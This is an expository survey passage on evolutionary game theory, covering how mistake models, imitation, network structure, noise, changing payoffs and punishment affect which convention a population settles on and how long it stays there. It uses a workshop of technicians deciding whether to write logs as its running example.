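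Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, derive the mistake rates from a choice. Their players have trembling hands, which they can steady with effort. Reducing the mistake rate takes more and more effort as the rate falls, and reducing it to zero is impossible. Each player stops where a little more care would cost as much as it saves. With one of their effort functions the resulting rate is

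ε = δ / (δ + loss),

where δ is the weight of effort relative to the payoffs. Suppose that a technician whose hand slips picks an action by coin toss. A slip then loses her ½ on average in the A convention and 1 in the B convention. At δ = 0.01 she slips 2% of the time in A and 1% of the time in B, and the ratio approaches two as δ shrinks. The rates differ by a factor instead of a power, so the counts of mistakes still decide the outcome. The difference also favours B, since people take more care where they have more to lose.

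Van Damme and Weibull need no further assumptions for symmetric two-action games, but they do when two groups with different payoffs play each other. In one example, matching on one action gives the two groups 5 and 1, matching on the other gives them 2 each, and a mismatch gives nothing. The first convention is risk-dominant, but members of one group lose only 1 by leaving it. If mistakes that lose 1 are vastly more common than mistakes that lose 2, this group can undermine the convention, and the process may not settle on a single prediction as mistakes become easier to avoid. Van Damme and Weibull exclude such cases by requiring that mistake rates respond smoothly enough to losses and that the two groups find mistakes similarly hard to avoid.

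This reply shows that one plausible account of mistakes can restore the original prediction, but not that every plausible account will. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the result comes from assuming that players consider payoff losses when they decide how careful to be, not from the costs of control. In the running game, losses and payoff levels favor different conventions, since B has the larger loss from deviating and A has the higher payoff.

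Bilancini and Boncinelli (2016), in *The Evolution of Conventions under Condition-Dependent Mistakes*, examine the other possibility, that people err less the more they earned in the previous period. Similarly, biologists have observed that organisms mutate more when they are in poor condition. In the model, whether such mistakes favour the efficient convention depends on how long partnerships last.

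Suppose each technician has one partner at a time and changes partners each period with probability q. If q is below 1/3, her best reply is always to do what her current partner does. A single mistake can then overturn either convention. The technician who errs is copied by her partner, the two later separate, each brings a new partner over, and the change spreads through the workshop without further mistakes. The technician who makes the first mistake earned 4 in the previous period if the convention is A and 2 if it is B, so that mistake is rarer in A, and A is stable.

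If partners change more often than that, a large workshop ends up in B, because leaving B then takes more mistakes than leaving A. When partners change very often, mistakes in the A convention also make further mistakes more likely, since a technician whose partner has switched to B earns 0 and so is more likely to err. In the B convention, a technician whose partner switches to A earns 3 and becomes more careful. Bilancini and Boncinelli show that such contagion can make the safe convention stable even in games where the efficient one is risk-dominant. They assume that the safe action does no better against the other action than against itself. The running game violates this assumption, but the reasoning carries over. Satisfied people may therefore keep a bad convention going if they rarely meet the same partner twice.

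### Deviating on purpose

Agents sometimes depart from a convention because they want to change it. In the intentional version of logit choice that Hwang and Rey-Bellet study, agents experiment only with actions that would give them a higher payoff if everyone adopted them. A technician who gets 4 in the A convention has no reason to try to start the B convention, where she would get 2, but a technician in the B convention might start writing logs in the hope that others will follow. If all deviations are of this kind, the workshop can move from B to A but not back.

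Suppose that accidents also happen. The only deviations in A's basin are then accidents, so deviation rates differ between basins, as Bergin and Lipman described. In a large workshop, A is stable if the accident rate falls faster than the square of the rate of deliberate deviations. The unequal rates have a behavioural explanation here, because some deviations are intentional.

The distinction between accidental and intentional deviations matters in a different way when two groups want different conventions. Hwang and Rey-Bellet apply both versions of logit choice to a bargaining game in which two groups must agree on how to divide a surplus. When deviations are accidental, mistakes by the group that stands to lose cause some of the moves away from equal division. When deviations are intentional, only the group that stands to gain can start a move, and the stable division becomes more equal.

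This account requires experimenters to have foresight, but the rest of the model assumes that they look only at current payoffs. A technician who writes logs alone gives up 2 every period for a benefit that depends on others joining her. Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, raises this objection and replaces the lone experimenter with people who agree to switch together. Two partners who move jointly from B to A immediately earn 4 instead of 2. If such agreements are rare but still much more common than unprofitable individual errors, the stable convention in a two-player game is the efficient one, which is A in the running game. Risk dominance matters only when efficiency does not determine the outcome.

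How many people must agree to switch to A depends on whom they work with. Two technicians who deal only with each other gain as soon as both switch. In a workshop of ten where everyone works with everyone, five who switch earn an average of about 1.8 each, less than the 2 they had before. Six would earn 2.2, but each of them would earn about 2.6 by going back to B while the other five stayed with A. This incentive to go back disappears only when eight have switched. For a population whose members meet widely, the case for A therefore requires most members to make agreements and keep them for a while against their individual interest.

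### Copying those who do well

Many people copy whoever is doing well instead of working out a best reply. In Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo's 1996 model of this behavior, agents meet random partners and adopt the action with the higher average payoff. Bilancini and Boncinelli report that the efficient convention is stable in this model once the population is large enough.

Suppose a workshop of 100 technicians is in the B convention, and each technician has one random partner per period. Two technicians play A by mistake. Usually each meets a B player and earns nothing, but occasionally they meet each other and earn 4 each, while everyone else earns 2. The others see that A earned twice as much and copy it. Two mistakes and a lucky meeting are therefore enough for the workshop to leave B, and the chance that two technicians who make the mistake meet each other doesn't fall as mistakes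 become rarer.

No comparable accident helps B. A technician who plays B in the A convention earns at most 3, which is less than the 4 that most of her colleagues earn. For B to look better, the B players must drag down the average of the A players by leaving many of them with nothing. If m technicians play B and all of them meet A players, the A players average

4(100 − 2m) / (100 − m),

which falls below 3 only when m exceeds 20. Leaving A thus takes 21 mistakes, and leaving B takes two. In a larger workshop the first number grows in proportion to the population while the second stays at two. In a very small one the advantage disappears. Among four technicians, a single mistaken B player earns 3 while the three A players average 2.7, so one mistake is enough to leave A.

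Copying alone does not produce this result. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, agents may also move towards the action with the higher average payoff, but B is stable because the matching is different. Everyone works with everyone else before anyone compares payoffs, so two A players among 100 spend nearly all their time with B players and average about 0.04. They cannot earn more by happening to be matched only with each other.

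In an intermediate case, the 100 technicians change partners at random ten times before comparing results. The two A players now come out ahead only if they meet in at least six of the ten rounds, which happens about twice in ten billion tries. A is still formally stable, because in the limit mistakes become rarer even than that. But at any mistake rate one could observe, a prediction based on this coincidence is of very little use. The important quantity in practice is how many partners people meet before they decide whom to copy.

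Other rules based on copying have similar effects. Guo cites work by Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer in which agents imitate the most successful agents on a network. Under some conditions on the network, only the efficient action can spread from a few adopters to everyone. In *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994), dissatisfied agents copy someone at random, and the efficient convention is sometimes stable.

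### Populations that mix different rules

People in a real workshop learn in different ways, and one person may calculate on Monday and copy a colleague on Tuesday. Newton's 2018 paper shows when such variety makes no difference. Its central idea is a property of a single agent's rule, defined by comparing a state of the workshop with its mirror image, in which every A player plays B and every B player plays A. A rule leans towards B if a switch from B to A in the original state is never more likely than the corresponding switch from A to B in the mirror image, even when the mirror image contains additional B players.

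Newton proves that mixing rules preserves this property. If two rules lean towards B, so does an agent who alternates between them. If all agents lean towards B, so does the whole population, whether the agents reconsider together or at different times. An earlier theorem by Marcin Peski then implies that B is stable. In the running game, best replies with equally likely mistakes, logit choice and probit choice all lean towards B, so B is stable under any combination of them. One can therefore check each type of agent separately, without drawing a tree.

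Concern for others can change which way a rule leans. Against a partner who is equally likely to play either action, B earns a technician 2.5 and A earns her 2. Her choice also affects her partner, who averages 3.5 if she writes a log and 1 if she doesn't. If she gives her partner's payoff a weight w relative to her own, A is the better choice against such a partner when

2 + 3.5w > 2.5 + w, that is, when w > 1/5.

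Therefore, if all members of a large workshop care about their partners more than a fifth as much as about themselves, A is the stable convention under either logit choice or equally likely mistakes.

For agents who copy the best performers, Newton's conditions are harder to meet. The favoured action has to pay more when everyone adopts it, and it has to earn at least as much as the other action when the two meet. In the running game, A satisfies only the first condition and B only the second, so the theorem makes no prediction. It also makes none for a workshop in which some members lean towards A and others towards B. That gap matters because people in the experiments Newton cites show elements of both best reply and imitation.

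### Learners who stay noisy

Stochastic stability describes what happens as the probability of a mistake approaches zero. Guo instead keeps the noise and studies experience-weighted attraction learning, which Camerer and Ho proposed in 1999. Each agent keeps a score for every action and chooses actions with higher scores more often. One parameter measures how closely her choices follow the scores, and another how quickly old scores fade. A third sets the weight she gives to what she would have earned from an action she did not choose. If that weight is one, she learns as if she held beliefs about what others will do. A weight of zero gives reinforcement learning, in which she learns only from the rewards she receives.

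When such agents play coordination games on a network, Guo finds that their behaviour generally settles down instead of cycling. If they are very inaccurate or very forgetful, they all end up favouring the risk-dominant action, even if they all favoured the efficient one at first. If they are accurate or have long memories, many outcomes are possible. As long as a mismatch doesn't reduce their payoffs too much, the agents can stay close to any Nash equilibrium of the network game, depending on where they begin.

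As a simplified case, suppose everyone in a very large workshop of logit choosers starts in the A convention and β is 3. About 5% of those who reconsider skip the log. This makes logs slightly less useful, so more people skip them, and the decline continues until almost everyone plays B. At β = 4, about 2% skip at first, the share settles at 2.4%, and the A convention survives. Below a β of about 3.1 the starting point makes no difference, and above it the workshop stays near whichever convention it is already close to.

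In a finite workshop, chance would eventually move the population from one convention to the other even when β is 4. Guo's results and stochastic stability therefore apply over different time horizons, although both favour B where noise is strong enough to erase the effect of the starting point. Guo finds that if the agents begin nearly undecided, the initial leanings of accurate agents and those at the centre of the network have the most influence, while those of forgetful agents have less.

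Mistakes also may not become rare everywhere. In *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, Ille lets both the mistake rate and the number of past plays that people consult depend on how much they have to lose. In symmetric games this leaves the stable convention unchanged. But where two actions have nearly equal payoffs, people have little reason to be careful, so they keep choosing almost at random. If the two basins of attraction are also similar in size, a population can remain in a mixed state with no convention. The running game's basins differ by a factor of two, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

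### Which model applies

The table gives the convention that each model favours in a large workshop playing the running game.

| How agents choose | Kind of mistake | Convention favoured | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the population, or copying the higher average after everyone has met everyone | Equally likely everywhere | B | Mistake rates in both conventions |
| Logit or probit choice | Rarer the more it costs | B | How the mistake rate changes with the payoff loss |
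| Best reply | Rate ε in B's basin, ε^a in A's | A if a is above 2, B if it is below | Mistake rates in both conventions at several levels of noise |
| Best reply | Rarer after a high payoff | A if a new partner is less than 1/3 likely each period, B if more | How long partnerships last, and whether low earners err more |
| Best reply | Mostly deliberate, by people who would gain from the new convention | A | Who deviates, and whether people can make agreements and keep them |
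| Copying the higher average after one random meeting | Equally likely everywhere | A | How many partners people meet before they compare payoffs |
| A mix of best reply, logit and probit choice | As for each rule | B | Whether some people imitate, or care about their partners' payoffs |
| Experience-weighted learning | Does not disappear | B if agents are very noisy or forgetful, otherwise depends on the start | Accuracy, memory and initial leanings |

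## Estimating how long a population stays in a convention

The counts show which convention is harder to leave. To find out how many periods each one lasts, we have to turn the counts into probabilities. Take the workshop of ten again, in which everyone switches at once to the action that did better last period and each technician then plays the opposite action with probability ε. The chance of a change depends only on which basin of attraction the workshop is in, so Kandori, Mailath and Rob could reduce the model to a chain with two states. Let u be the chance that the workshop leaves A's basin in a given period, and v the chance that it leaves B's. The average number of periods it stays is then

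in A: 1/u

in B: 1/v.

At ε = 0.1, the probability u of at least three errors among ten people is 0.070, and the probability v of at least eight errors is about 0.00000037. The workshop therefore stays in A for about 14 periods and in B for about 2.7 million.

Individual stays vary widely around these averages. The chance of leaving is the same in every period, so a workshop that has kept A for a year is as likely to leave it in the next period as one that adopted A yesterday. At ε = 0.1, half the workshops that start in A leave it within ten periods, and about one in forty keeps it for more than fifty.

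The same two probabilities show how fast the starting point loses its influence. If the workshop starts in A, the chance of finding it there after t periods is

m + (1 − m)(1 − u − v)^t, where m = v/(u + v).

Here m is A's share of time in the stationary distribution, and the second term is what remains of the starting point's effect. Since v is tiny, how fast this effect fades depends almost entirely on u. The forecast that the workshop will be in B is therefore fairly safe after a few times the average length of a stay in A. After fifty periods, the chance that the workshop is still in A is below 3%.

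The next table shows the same calculation for other mistake rates and for a population of forty technicians, where leaving A takes 13 mistakes and leaving B takes 28.

| Technicians | Mistake rate | Average stay in A (periods) | Average stay in B (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 14 | 2.7 million |
| 10 | 0.01 | 8,800 | 226 trillion |
| 40 | 0.2 | 23 | 87 billion |
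| 40 | 0.1 | 11,300 | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 40 | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |

When the mistake rate ε among ten technicians falls from 0.1 to 0.01, B's share of time moves even closer to one, but a workshop that starts in A also takes much longer to leave it. If a period is a week, the average wait rises from about three months to 168 years. Leaving A takes three mistakes and leaving B takes eight, so for small ε the average stay grows like 1/ε³ in A and 1/ε⁸ in B. As ε approaches zero, B's share of time therefore approaches one, and the average wait to leave A grows without limit.

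A larger workshop has a similar effect. At a mistake rate of 0.1, each additional technician in a large workshop makes the average stay in A about 22% longer and the average stay in B about 2.5 times as long.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob calculated average waiting times for the students with two computer systems, where the payoffs are 2 and 1 and the better system is the stable convention. At a mistake rate of 0.1, ten students take 78 periods on average to leave the worse system, and forty students take about 54,000. In *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, Sandholm (1998) used the same payoffs and mistake rate for 200 people and found an average of 6.57 × 10¹⁸ periods, which is about 200 billion years even if each period lasts only a second.

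Kandori, Mailath and Rob remarked that independent mistakes would not dislodge the QWERTY keyboard in any reasonable time. In Young's version of that game, where matching on Dvorak gives a payoff of 5 and matching on QWERTY gives 4, four ninths of the typists would have to switch to Dvorak by mistake at the same time. With only 1,000 typists and a mistake rate of 0.1, this would take more than 10¹⁷⁰ periods on average.

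This estimate depends heavily on deviations being independent. Suppose the workshop's logging software fails once in 500 periods and nobody can write a log that day. All the technicians then depart from A together, so A lasts no more than about 500 periods on average, however many technicians there are. When estimating how long a real convention will last, knowing what could make many people deviate at once is therefore at least as important as knowing how often one person does.

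### Whether the long run ever arrives

These numbers are the basis of the best-known objection to stochastic stability as a forecast. Binmore and Samuelson, drawing on work with Richard Vaughan, distinguish four horizons. In the short run, a population stays close to where it began. In the medium run, it starts to respond to payoffs. In the long run, it reaches an equilibrium that depends on its starting point. Its history stops mattering only in the ultralong run, when random shocks have moved it between equilibria many times. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's "long-run equilibrium" belongs to this fourth horizon.

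Sandholm concludes that stochastic stability gives a credible prediction for a well-mixed population only if the population stays small. Otherwise the better forecast is the convention whose basin the population started in. For example, with a mistake rate of 0.1 and weekly periods, once the founder introduced logs, the workshop of forty would keep writing them for an average of 217 years, although writing logs is not the stochastically stable convention.

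The objection is stronger if the population is growing. Sandholm reports, from his work with Ady Pauzner, that even very slow growth can make the first convention permanent. If mistakes are rare enough, a growing population will almost certainly never switch.

Suppose the workshop of forty starts in A, has a mistake rate of 0.1 and hires one technician every hundred periods. The chance of leaving A in a given period falls roughly geometrically as the workshop grows, so the chances over all future periods add up to about 5%. The workshop therefore has at least a 95% chance of keeping A forever, whereas a workshop that stayed at forty would be certain to leave A eventually.

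None of this contradicts the theorems, which concern populations of fixed size over unlimited time. But anyone who wants to use them as forecasts needs a reason to expect faster change, and economists have proposed several.

One proposal makes the learning itself noisy. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, an agent who gets a chance to revise compares her latest payoff, which is partly luck, with a fixed aspiration. If the payoff falls short, she drops her action and copies someone at random. Every state has both satisfied and dissatisfied agents, so the population can drift a long way toward an action that pays less on average. It needs a mutation only to bring back an action that has died out, because agents can copy only actions that someone is using.

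The difference in speed can be enormous. Binmore and Samuelson report an example with 100 agents, a mutation rate of 0.001 and a risk-dominant action that becomes the best reply once 33 others play it. The model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob takes about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods to switch to that action, while the noisy learners take about 300,000. Halving the mutation rate roughly doubles the time for the noisy learners but multiplies it by more than eight billion in the Kandori, Mailath and Rob model.

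But noisy learning does not remove the effect of population size. Suppose a technician who revises drops her action with a probability that falls steadily from 0.5 at a payoff of 0 to 0.1 at a payoff of 4. B is again the stable convention, and in a large workshop each additional technician lengthens the stay in A by about 10%, compared with 22% above. Rarer mutations don't raise this figure. Still, a workshop of 1,000 would need more than 10⁴⁰ periods to leave A. Noisy learning makes the prediction relevant to populations of dozens or perhaps a hundred, but hardly to a whole industry.

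A second proposal involves switching costs, which Norman (2003), in *The Evolution of Coordination under Inertia*, shows can speed up change, although one would expect them to slow it down. Suppose a technician in the workshop of forty has 0.3 deducted from her payoff whenever she deliberately changes her action. If between 24 and 31 technicians play A, neither action is better by enough to justify switching, so nobody corrects a mistake. Nine mistakes now bring the workshop from A into this range. Since most technicians there still play A, further mistakes are mostly from A to B, and they usually take the number playing A below 24 within a few periods. At a mistake rate of 0.1, the workshop's average stay in A falls from 11,300 periods to fewer than 100.

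The resting states near the threshold serve as the steps in the step-by-step evolution that Ellison described. Norman also finds that a larger population has more of these steps, which weakens the effect of population size on the waiting time. When switching costs vary at random between people and over time, they also make it harder to leave either convention in the first place. In Norman's model, such costs shorten the wait only if the average cost is low enough and the population is large enough.

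### Learners in a ring

The most influential reply concerns who meets whom. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) models a large population in which each player interacts with a small set of neighbours. Ellison concludes that history largely decides the outcome when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but that evolutionary forces may well decide it when people meet only a few others.

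Suppose the technicians sit in a ring and each swaps jobs only with her two neighbours. If both neighbours play A, playing A earns her 4 on average and playing B earns her 3, so she plays A. If one plays A and the other plays B, A earns her 2 on average and B earns her 2.5, so she plays B. She also plays B if both neighbours do, so one neighbour playing B is enough to make her choose it.

Now suppose everyone plays A and two technicians who sit side by side switch to B by mistake. Each has a B neighbour, so both stay with B. The technicians on either side of the pair now have a B neighbour too, so they switch, and the B cluster grows from two to four. It gains two more members each period through learning alone, until the whole ring plays B. With forty technicians, this takes 19 periods.

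Clusters of A shrink instead. If five adjacent technicians switch to A in a ring of B players, the two at the ends each have a B neighbour and switch back. Three remain, then one, and then none. To break up the B convention, mistakes must leave no two B players side by side, because B would spread again from any such pair. As Sandholm notes, this takes simultaneous mistakes by at least half the population.

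Two neighbours are much more likely to err in the same period than 13 people out of forty. In a ring of forty, some pair of neighbours does so about once every three periods at a mistake rate of 0.1, and about once every 250 periods at a rate of 0.01. The workshop in which everyone works with everyone would stay in A for 11,300 periods at a rate of 0.1 and 1.1 × 10¹⁶ periods at 0.01.

B can spread even without such a pair. When only one technician switches to B by mistake, her two neighbours switch to B while she goes back to A. B then spreads outwards in both directions, taking every second seat. Another mistake in one of the gaps spreads B to the remaining seats in the same way.

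The size of the ring hardly affects how long the switch to B takes. A longer ring takes longer to cross, but it also has more places where B can start to spread. At a mistake rate of 0.01, about one technician in a hundred makes a mistake in each period, so in a very long ring B spreads from many places at once. After about 20 periods, roughly nine in ten technicians play B, whether there are ten thousand of them or a million.

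Weidenholzer's survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010) lists two further advantages of models with local interaction. In well-mixed populations, the results can change with the assumptions about mistakes, as Bergin and Lipman showed, and when one adds actions that no sensible player would choose. In a large enough population with local interaction, neither change affects the prediction for two-action games, because a small cluster of players using the risk-dominant action can still take over. But Weidenholzer notes that with three or more actions and no ½-dominant one, local and global interaction may lead to different conventions.

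This faster change makes the prediction more credible, but it doesn't improve the outcome. In a ring of students, the better computer system would spread from two neighbours, since it is risk-dominant as well as efficient. In the ring of technicians, inspection from scratch spreads instead and halves everyone's pay. Change is so slow in a well-mixed workshop that if a founder has trained her staff to write logs, this efficient convention will probably outlast the business. If she seats them in a ring, they will stop writing logs within weeks. In the experiment in *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), people playing with their neighbours around a circle also eventually reached the risk-dominant equilibrium.

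### Which networks are fast

A ring with two neighbours each is an extreme case. If every technician works with the six nearest people on each side, she chooses B once at least five of these twelve do. Six adjacent mistakes are then enough to start a cluster that spreads. At a mistake rate of 0.1, the chance that six particular neighbours all make mistakes in the same period is one in a million, compared with one in a hundred for two. The wait for B therefore grows quickly with the number of neighbours, though it still doesn't grow with the population.

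The pattern of links matters too. If the technicians are on a square grid and each works with the four people next to her, she now needs two B neighbours before B is better. In a two-by-two block of B players, every member has two B neighbours and stays with B, but each person just outside has only one and stays with A. The block doesn't spread until further mistakes occur along its edge.

If the technicians also work with their diagonal neighbours, each has eight partners and needs three of them on B. A technician next to the middle of one side of a three-by-three block of B players has exactly three, so she switches, and the block spreads across the grid without any further mistakes. A rectangular block of A players does not last on either grid, because the technicians at its corners have too few A partners and switch to B.

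In 2000, Stephen Morris studied when an action can spread from a finite group across an infinite network through best replies alone. According to *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026), his main message is that slow neighbourhood growth supports such contagion. On a ring, each extra link a person follows lets her reach two more people. In a network with many random long-distance links, the number of people she can reach multiplies at each step. Most of a group's links in such a network go to outsiders, so its members meet the old action more often than the new one.

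*The spread of innovations in social networks* (Montanari and Saberi, 2010) uses this idea to derive a convergence rate for general networks. Its central quantity, the tilted cutwidth, measures the hardest point on the easiest route from one convention to the other.

To apply such a measure to the workshop, we can value each link as in the calculation for logit choice (the rule under which mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer): 1 if both technicians play A, 2 if both play B and 0 if they differ. When a group switches from A to B, the total falls by 1 for every link between the group and the others, and rises by 1 for every link inside the group. On the ring, the first technician to switch lowers the total by 2. Once her neighbour has also switched, the total is 1 below its starting value, and a third adjacent switch brings it back to that value. The largest loss as B spreads from neighbour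 to neighbour is therefore 2, however long the ring is.

If everyone works with everyone, each early switcher is linked to almost the entire workshop. The loss peaks at about N²/6, when a third of the N technicians have switched. Technicians average their payoffs over their partners, so we divide the peak loss by the number of partners, which gives 1 for the ring and about N/6 for the well-mixed workshop.

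Under logit choice with sensitivity β to payoffs, the time the population stays in A grows roughly like e to the power of β times this number. With β = 4 and 60 technicians, this gives e⁴, or about 55, and e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. These figures omit factors that depend on how often technicians revise, but those factors are small compared with the difference between the two figures.

Long-distance links help a disease spread because one contact can be enough to pass it on, but they slow the spread of a convention. A technician switches to B only when a large enough share of her partners play it, and long-distance links scatter the early adopters too thinly for that. Montanari and Saberi find that a new convention spreads much more slowly on well-connected networks with many long-range links than on networks where people interact mainly with those nearby.

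### Selection when noise does not vanish

So far, fast change has depended on the network. Change can also be fast when mistakes are not extremely rare. Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, show that a new action spreads fast whatever the size and structure of the network, provided its payoff gain is large enough and people's responses are noisy enough. They also give a simple way to calculate an upper bound on the expected time this takes.

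The very large well-mixed workshop of logit choosers described earlier shows why. When β is 3, the first few skipped logs are enough to start a decline from A to B. In a period-by-period calculation, nine in ten technicians play B after each has revised about 18 times. When β is 2, this takes about six revisions each.

Neither number depends on how many technicians there are, because the workshop doesn't have to wait for unusually many of them to make mistakes at once. At β = 4, the 2% of technicians who err at first are too few to start the decline. A large workshop then stays near A until unusually many mistakes do coincide, and the wait grows exponentially with the number of technicians. A modest difference in noise can therefore determine whether the change takes weeks or, in practice, never happens.

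Kreindler and Young derived their bound for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours and chooses between the status quo and one innovation. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2020) extends it to networks of any shape, including those where influence runs in only one direction, and to several competing innovations. Such bounds are useful because in most real populations nobody knows the exact network, and the links keep changing.

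An innovation that spreads fast need not be an improvement, because logit choice depends only on the difference between a technician's own two payoffs. In the running game, that difference favours B (skipping logs) on average, even though everyone would be better off with A (writing them). Skipping logs therefore spreads fast, while noise does little to help a population return to writing them. If everyone starts with B and β is 3, only 0.2% of those who revise write a log, and the share of A stays near that level.

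When a game has three or more actions, a large population at a given level of noise may not follow the stochastically stable convention. In *Long-Run Behavior of Stochastic Evolutionary Games with Many Players*, Miękisz (2012) studies logit learners on a square grid and reverses the usual order of the limits, keeping the noise low but fixed while the population grows. In some of his games, one action is both efficient and the best reply to anyone who plays it half the time. This action is stochastically stable, but if the noise is low and the population is large enough, people rarely play it.

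Miękisz draws an analogy with physics, where a system at a positive temperature balances low energy against a large number of possible arrangements. If small departures from a rival convention are fairly likely, there are many states in which almost everyone follows it and a few people do something else. Each of these states may be less likely than full agreement on the stable convention, but together they can be more likely than that convention and all the states close to it. As the noise goes to zero in a population of fixed size, the departures disappear and the population spends nearly all its time in the stable convention. A small advantage in this limit is therefore weak evidence about a large population whose members still make mistakes.

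### Payoffs that keep changing

Payoffs also change, as tools improve and prices move. Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001), in *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*, let the payoffs follow a random walk and give each player only occasional chances to change her action. Their players are fully rational and anticipate what others will do before their own next chance to revise. They don't learn from the past or make mistakes. If these chances come often, everyone switches to the currently risk-dominant action at the first opportunity, whatever the rest of the population is doing.

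To apply this to the workshop, take Carlsson and van Damme's version of the game, in which B gives x + 1 against A and x against B, and let x change over time. A technician who revises her choice when x is just below 3 knows that x may soon rise above 3 while she is still committed, and that others would then switch to B, so she chooses B now. The same reasoning then applies at successively lower values of x, as it did with small errors of observation, and leads to the same cutoff, x = 3/2.

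This result depends on the technicians' expectations as well as on changing payoffs. Technicians who look only at current payoffs would keep A until x exceeded 3, since below that A gives a higher payoff as long as everyone else plays it. The rational technicians expect one another to switch, so they leave A as soon as x passes 3/2 and return to it if x falls below 3/2 again.

History can still matter if players are impatient. Burdzy and colleagues also consider payoffs that hardly change while the chances to revise remain infrequent. Let k be the rate at which such chances arrive, r the rate at which players discount the future, and p the share who play A. In the running game, their condition for choosing A becomes

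p > 2/3 + k/(3r).

When r is much larger than k, players care mainly about the present and the threshold is close to the familiar 2/3. At r = 2k it rises to 5/6, and if r is no larger than k, even a workshop where everyone plays A will abandon it. When each technician can revise once a year on average, A survives only if technicians value a payoff a year away at less than about 37% of the same payoff today. Few businesses discount the future that heavily.

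This result assumes much more about the players than stochastic stability does. They must know the payoffs and the current state of the population, reason through a long chain of expectations, and believe that the payoffs could move far enough to make either action the better one regardless of what others do. When these conditions hold, the population reaches the risk-dominant convention almost as fast as people can change their actions. If people react only to what they see today, the speed depends on how noisy their choices are and how many others each person deals with.

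## Adding punishment for those who deviate

So far, a technician who breaks with the local custom has lost only the payoff she would have gained by matching her partner. In many groups her partner would also complain, dock her pay or refuse to work with her again. These sanctions lower her payoff from a mismatch, which changes the threshold and the mistake counts.

### Who fines whom

Suppose a technician can impose a fine f on a partner who plays the other action, and for now fining costs her nothing. If only B players fine, an A player who meets a B player earns −f instead of 0. A is then the better choice when 4p − f(1 − p) > 2 + p, which gives

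p > (2 + f) / (3 + f).

The threshold starts at 2/3 and approaches one as the fine grows. B becomes harder to leave and A becomes easier to leave.

If only A players fine, a B player who meets an A player earns 3 − f, and the condition becomes

p > 2 / (3 + f).

When f exceeds 1, this threshold is below one half, so A is risk-dominant as well as efficient. A fine of 3 cancels everything a B player gains from her partner's log, which makes the payoffs the same as in the workshop with incompatible systems.

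If each side fines the other, A is the better choice when

p > (2 + f) / (3 + 2f).

As the fine f grows, this threshold falls towards one half but never reaches it, so B stays risk-dominant by a shrinking margin.

The next table shows the workshop of ten with a fine of 3. Everyone switches at once to the action that earned more, with an error rate of 0.1. All these figures are calculated from the model, not observed.

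| Who fines | Threshold | Mistakes to leave A | Mistakes to leave B | Average stay in A (periods) | Average stay in B (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2/3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 2.7 million |
| Only B players | 5/6 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 110 million |
| Only A players | 1/3 | 7 | 4 | 110,000 | 78 |
| Both | 5/9 | 5 | 6 | 610 | 6,800 |

Surprisingly, mutual fines shorten the stay in B. When all mistakes are equally likely, a fine only moves the threshold, here towards the middle, and doesn't make anyone more careful.

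Under logit choice, where mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, mutual fines make both conventions last longer. In a large workshop with f = 3, the payoff loss per agent needed to leave B rises from 0.67 to about 1.39, and the loss needed to leave A rises from 0.17 to about 0.89. The difference between the two losses is exactly one half whatever the fine, so mutual fines don't change the ratio of time spent in the two conventions. But the workshop's starting point matters for much longer. A large workshop of logit choosers now keeps the A convention if β, their sensitivity to payoffs, is above about 0.63, compared with 3.1 without fines.

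### Punishment can support almost any rule

In 1992, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson argued that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. Suppose the members of a group punish everyone who breaks a rule, and also everyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker. If being punished is worse than following the rule and helping to punish, each member does best to do both. This reasoning applies whatever the rule requires. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of what punishment can maintain.

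The argument shows that many customs could last, but not which one a group will have. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, this gap led theorists to build many models of cultural selection, in which groups compete, to explain how groups come to have cooperative customs. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* notes that the competition need not be violent, because people may also copy prestigious groups or move to them.

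Stochastic stability gives a different answer, which applies within a single group. Each custom that punishment supports is a convention, so we can count the mistakes needed to leave it. Suppose the technicians could adopt a rule that everyone wears a red hat. The hat is useless and costs its wearer 0.5 per period, but hat wearers fine bareheaded partners 3. If a share p of the workshop wears hats, a bareheaded technician pays 3p in fines on average, so wearing a hat is worthwhile once p exceeds 1/6. Mistakes by a sixth of the workshop are enough to introduce the rule, while abolishing it takes mistakes by five sixths, so the rule is stochastically stable even though everyone would be better off without it.

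Under these assumptions, a useless rule that lowers each follower's payoff by g is stable if the fine f exceeds 2g. If bareheaded technicians fine hat wearers just as heavily, the rule is never stable, because the threshold becomes (g + f)/(2f), which is above one half. The prediction therefore depends on whether a rule's supporters punish more than its opponents do.

For more than two possible customs, Hwang and Rey-Bellet give conditions under which the convention hardest to leave is still the stable one under logit choice.

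Competition between groups can favour A, even though mistakes within each workshop favour B. A workshop in the A convention earns twice as much as one in the B convention, so it may grow faster or attract imitators. Which force is stronger depends on how often groups replace or copy one another compared with how often they change from within.

### When punishers save the cost

Fining someone usually takes some effort, if only the time for an argument. If only A players impose fines, and each fine they impose lowers their payoff by k, the threshold becomes (2 + k)/(3 + f + k). A is then risk-dominant only if f is greater than 1 + k.

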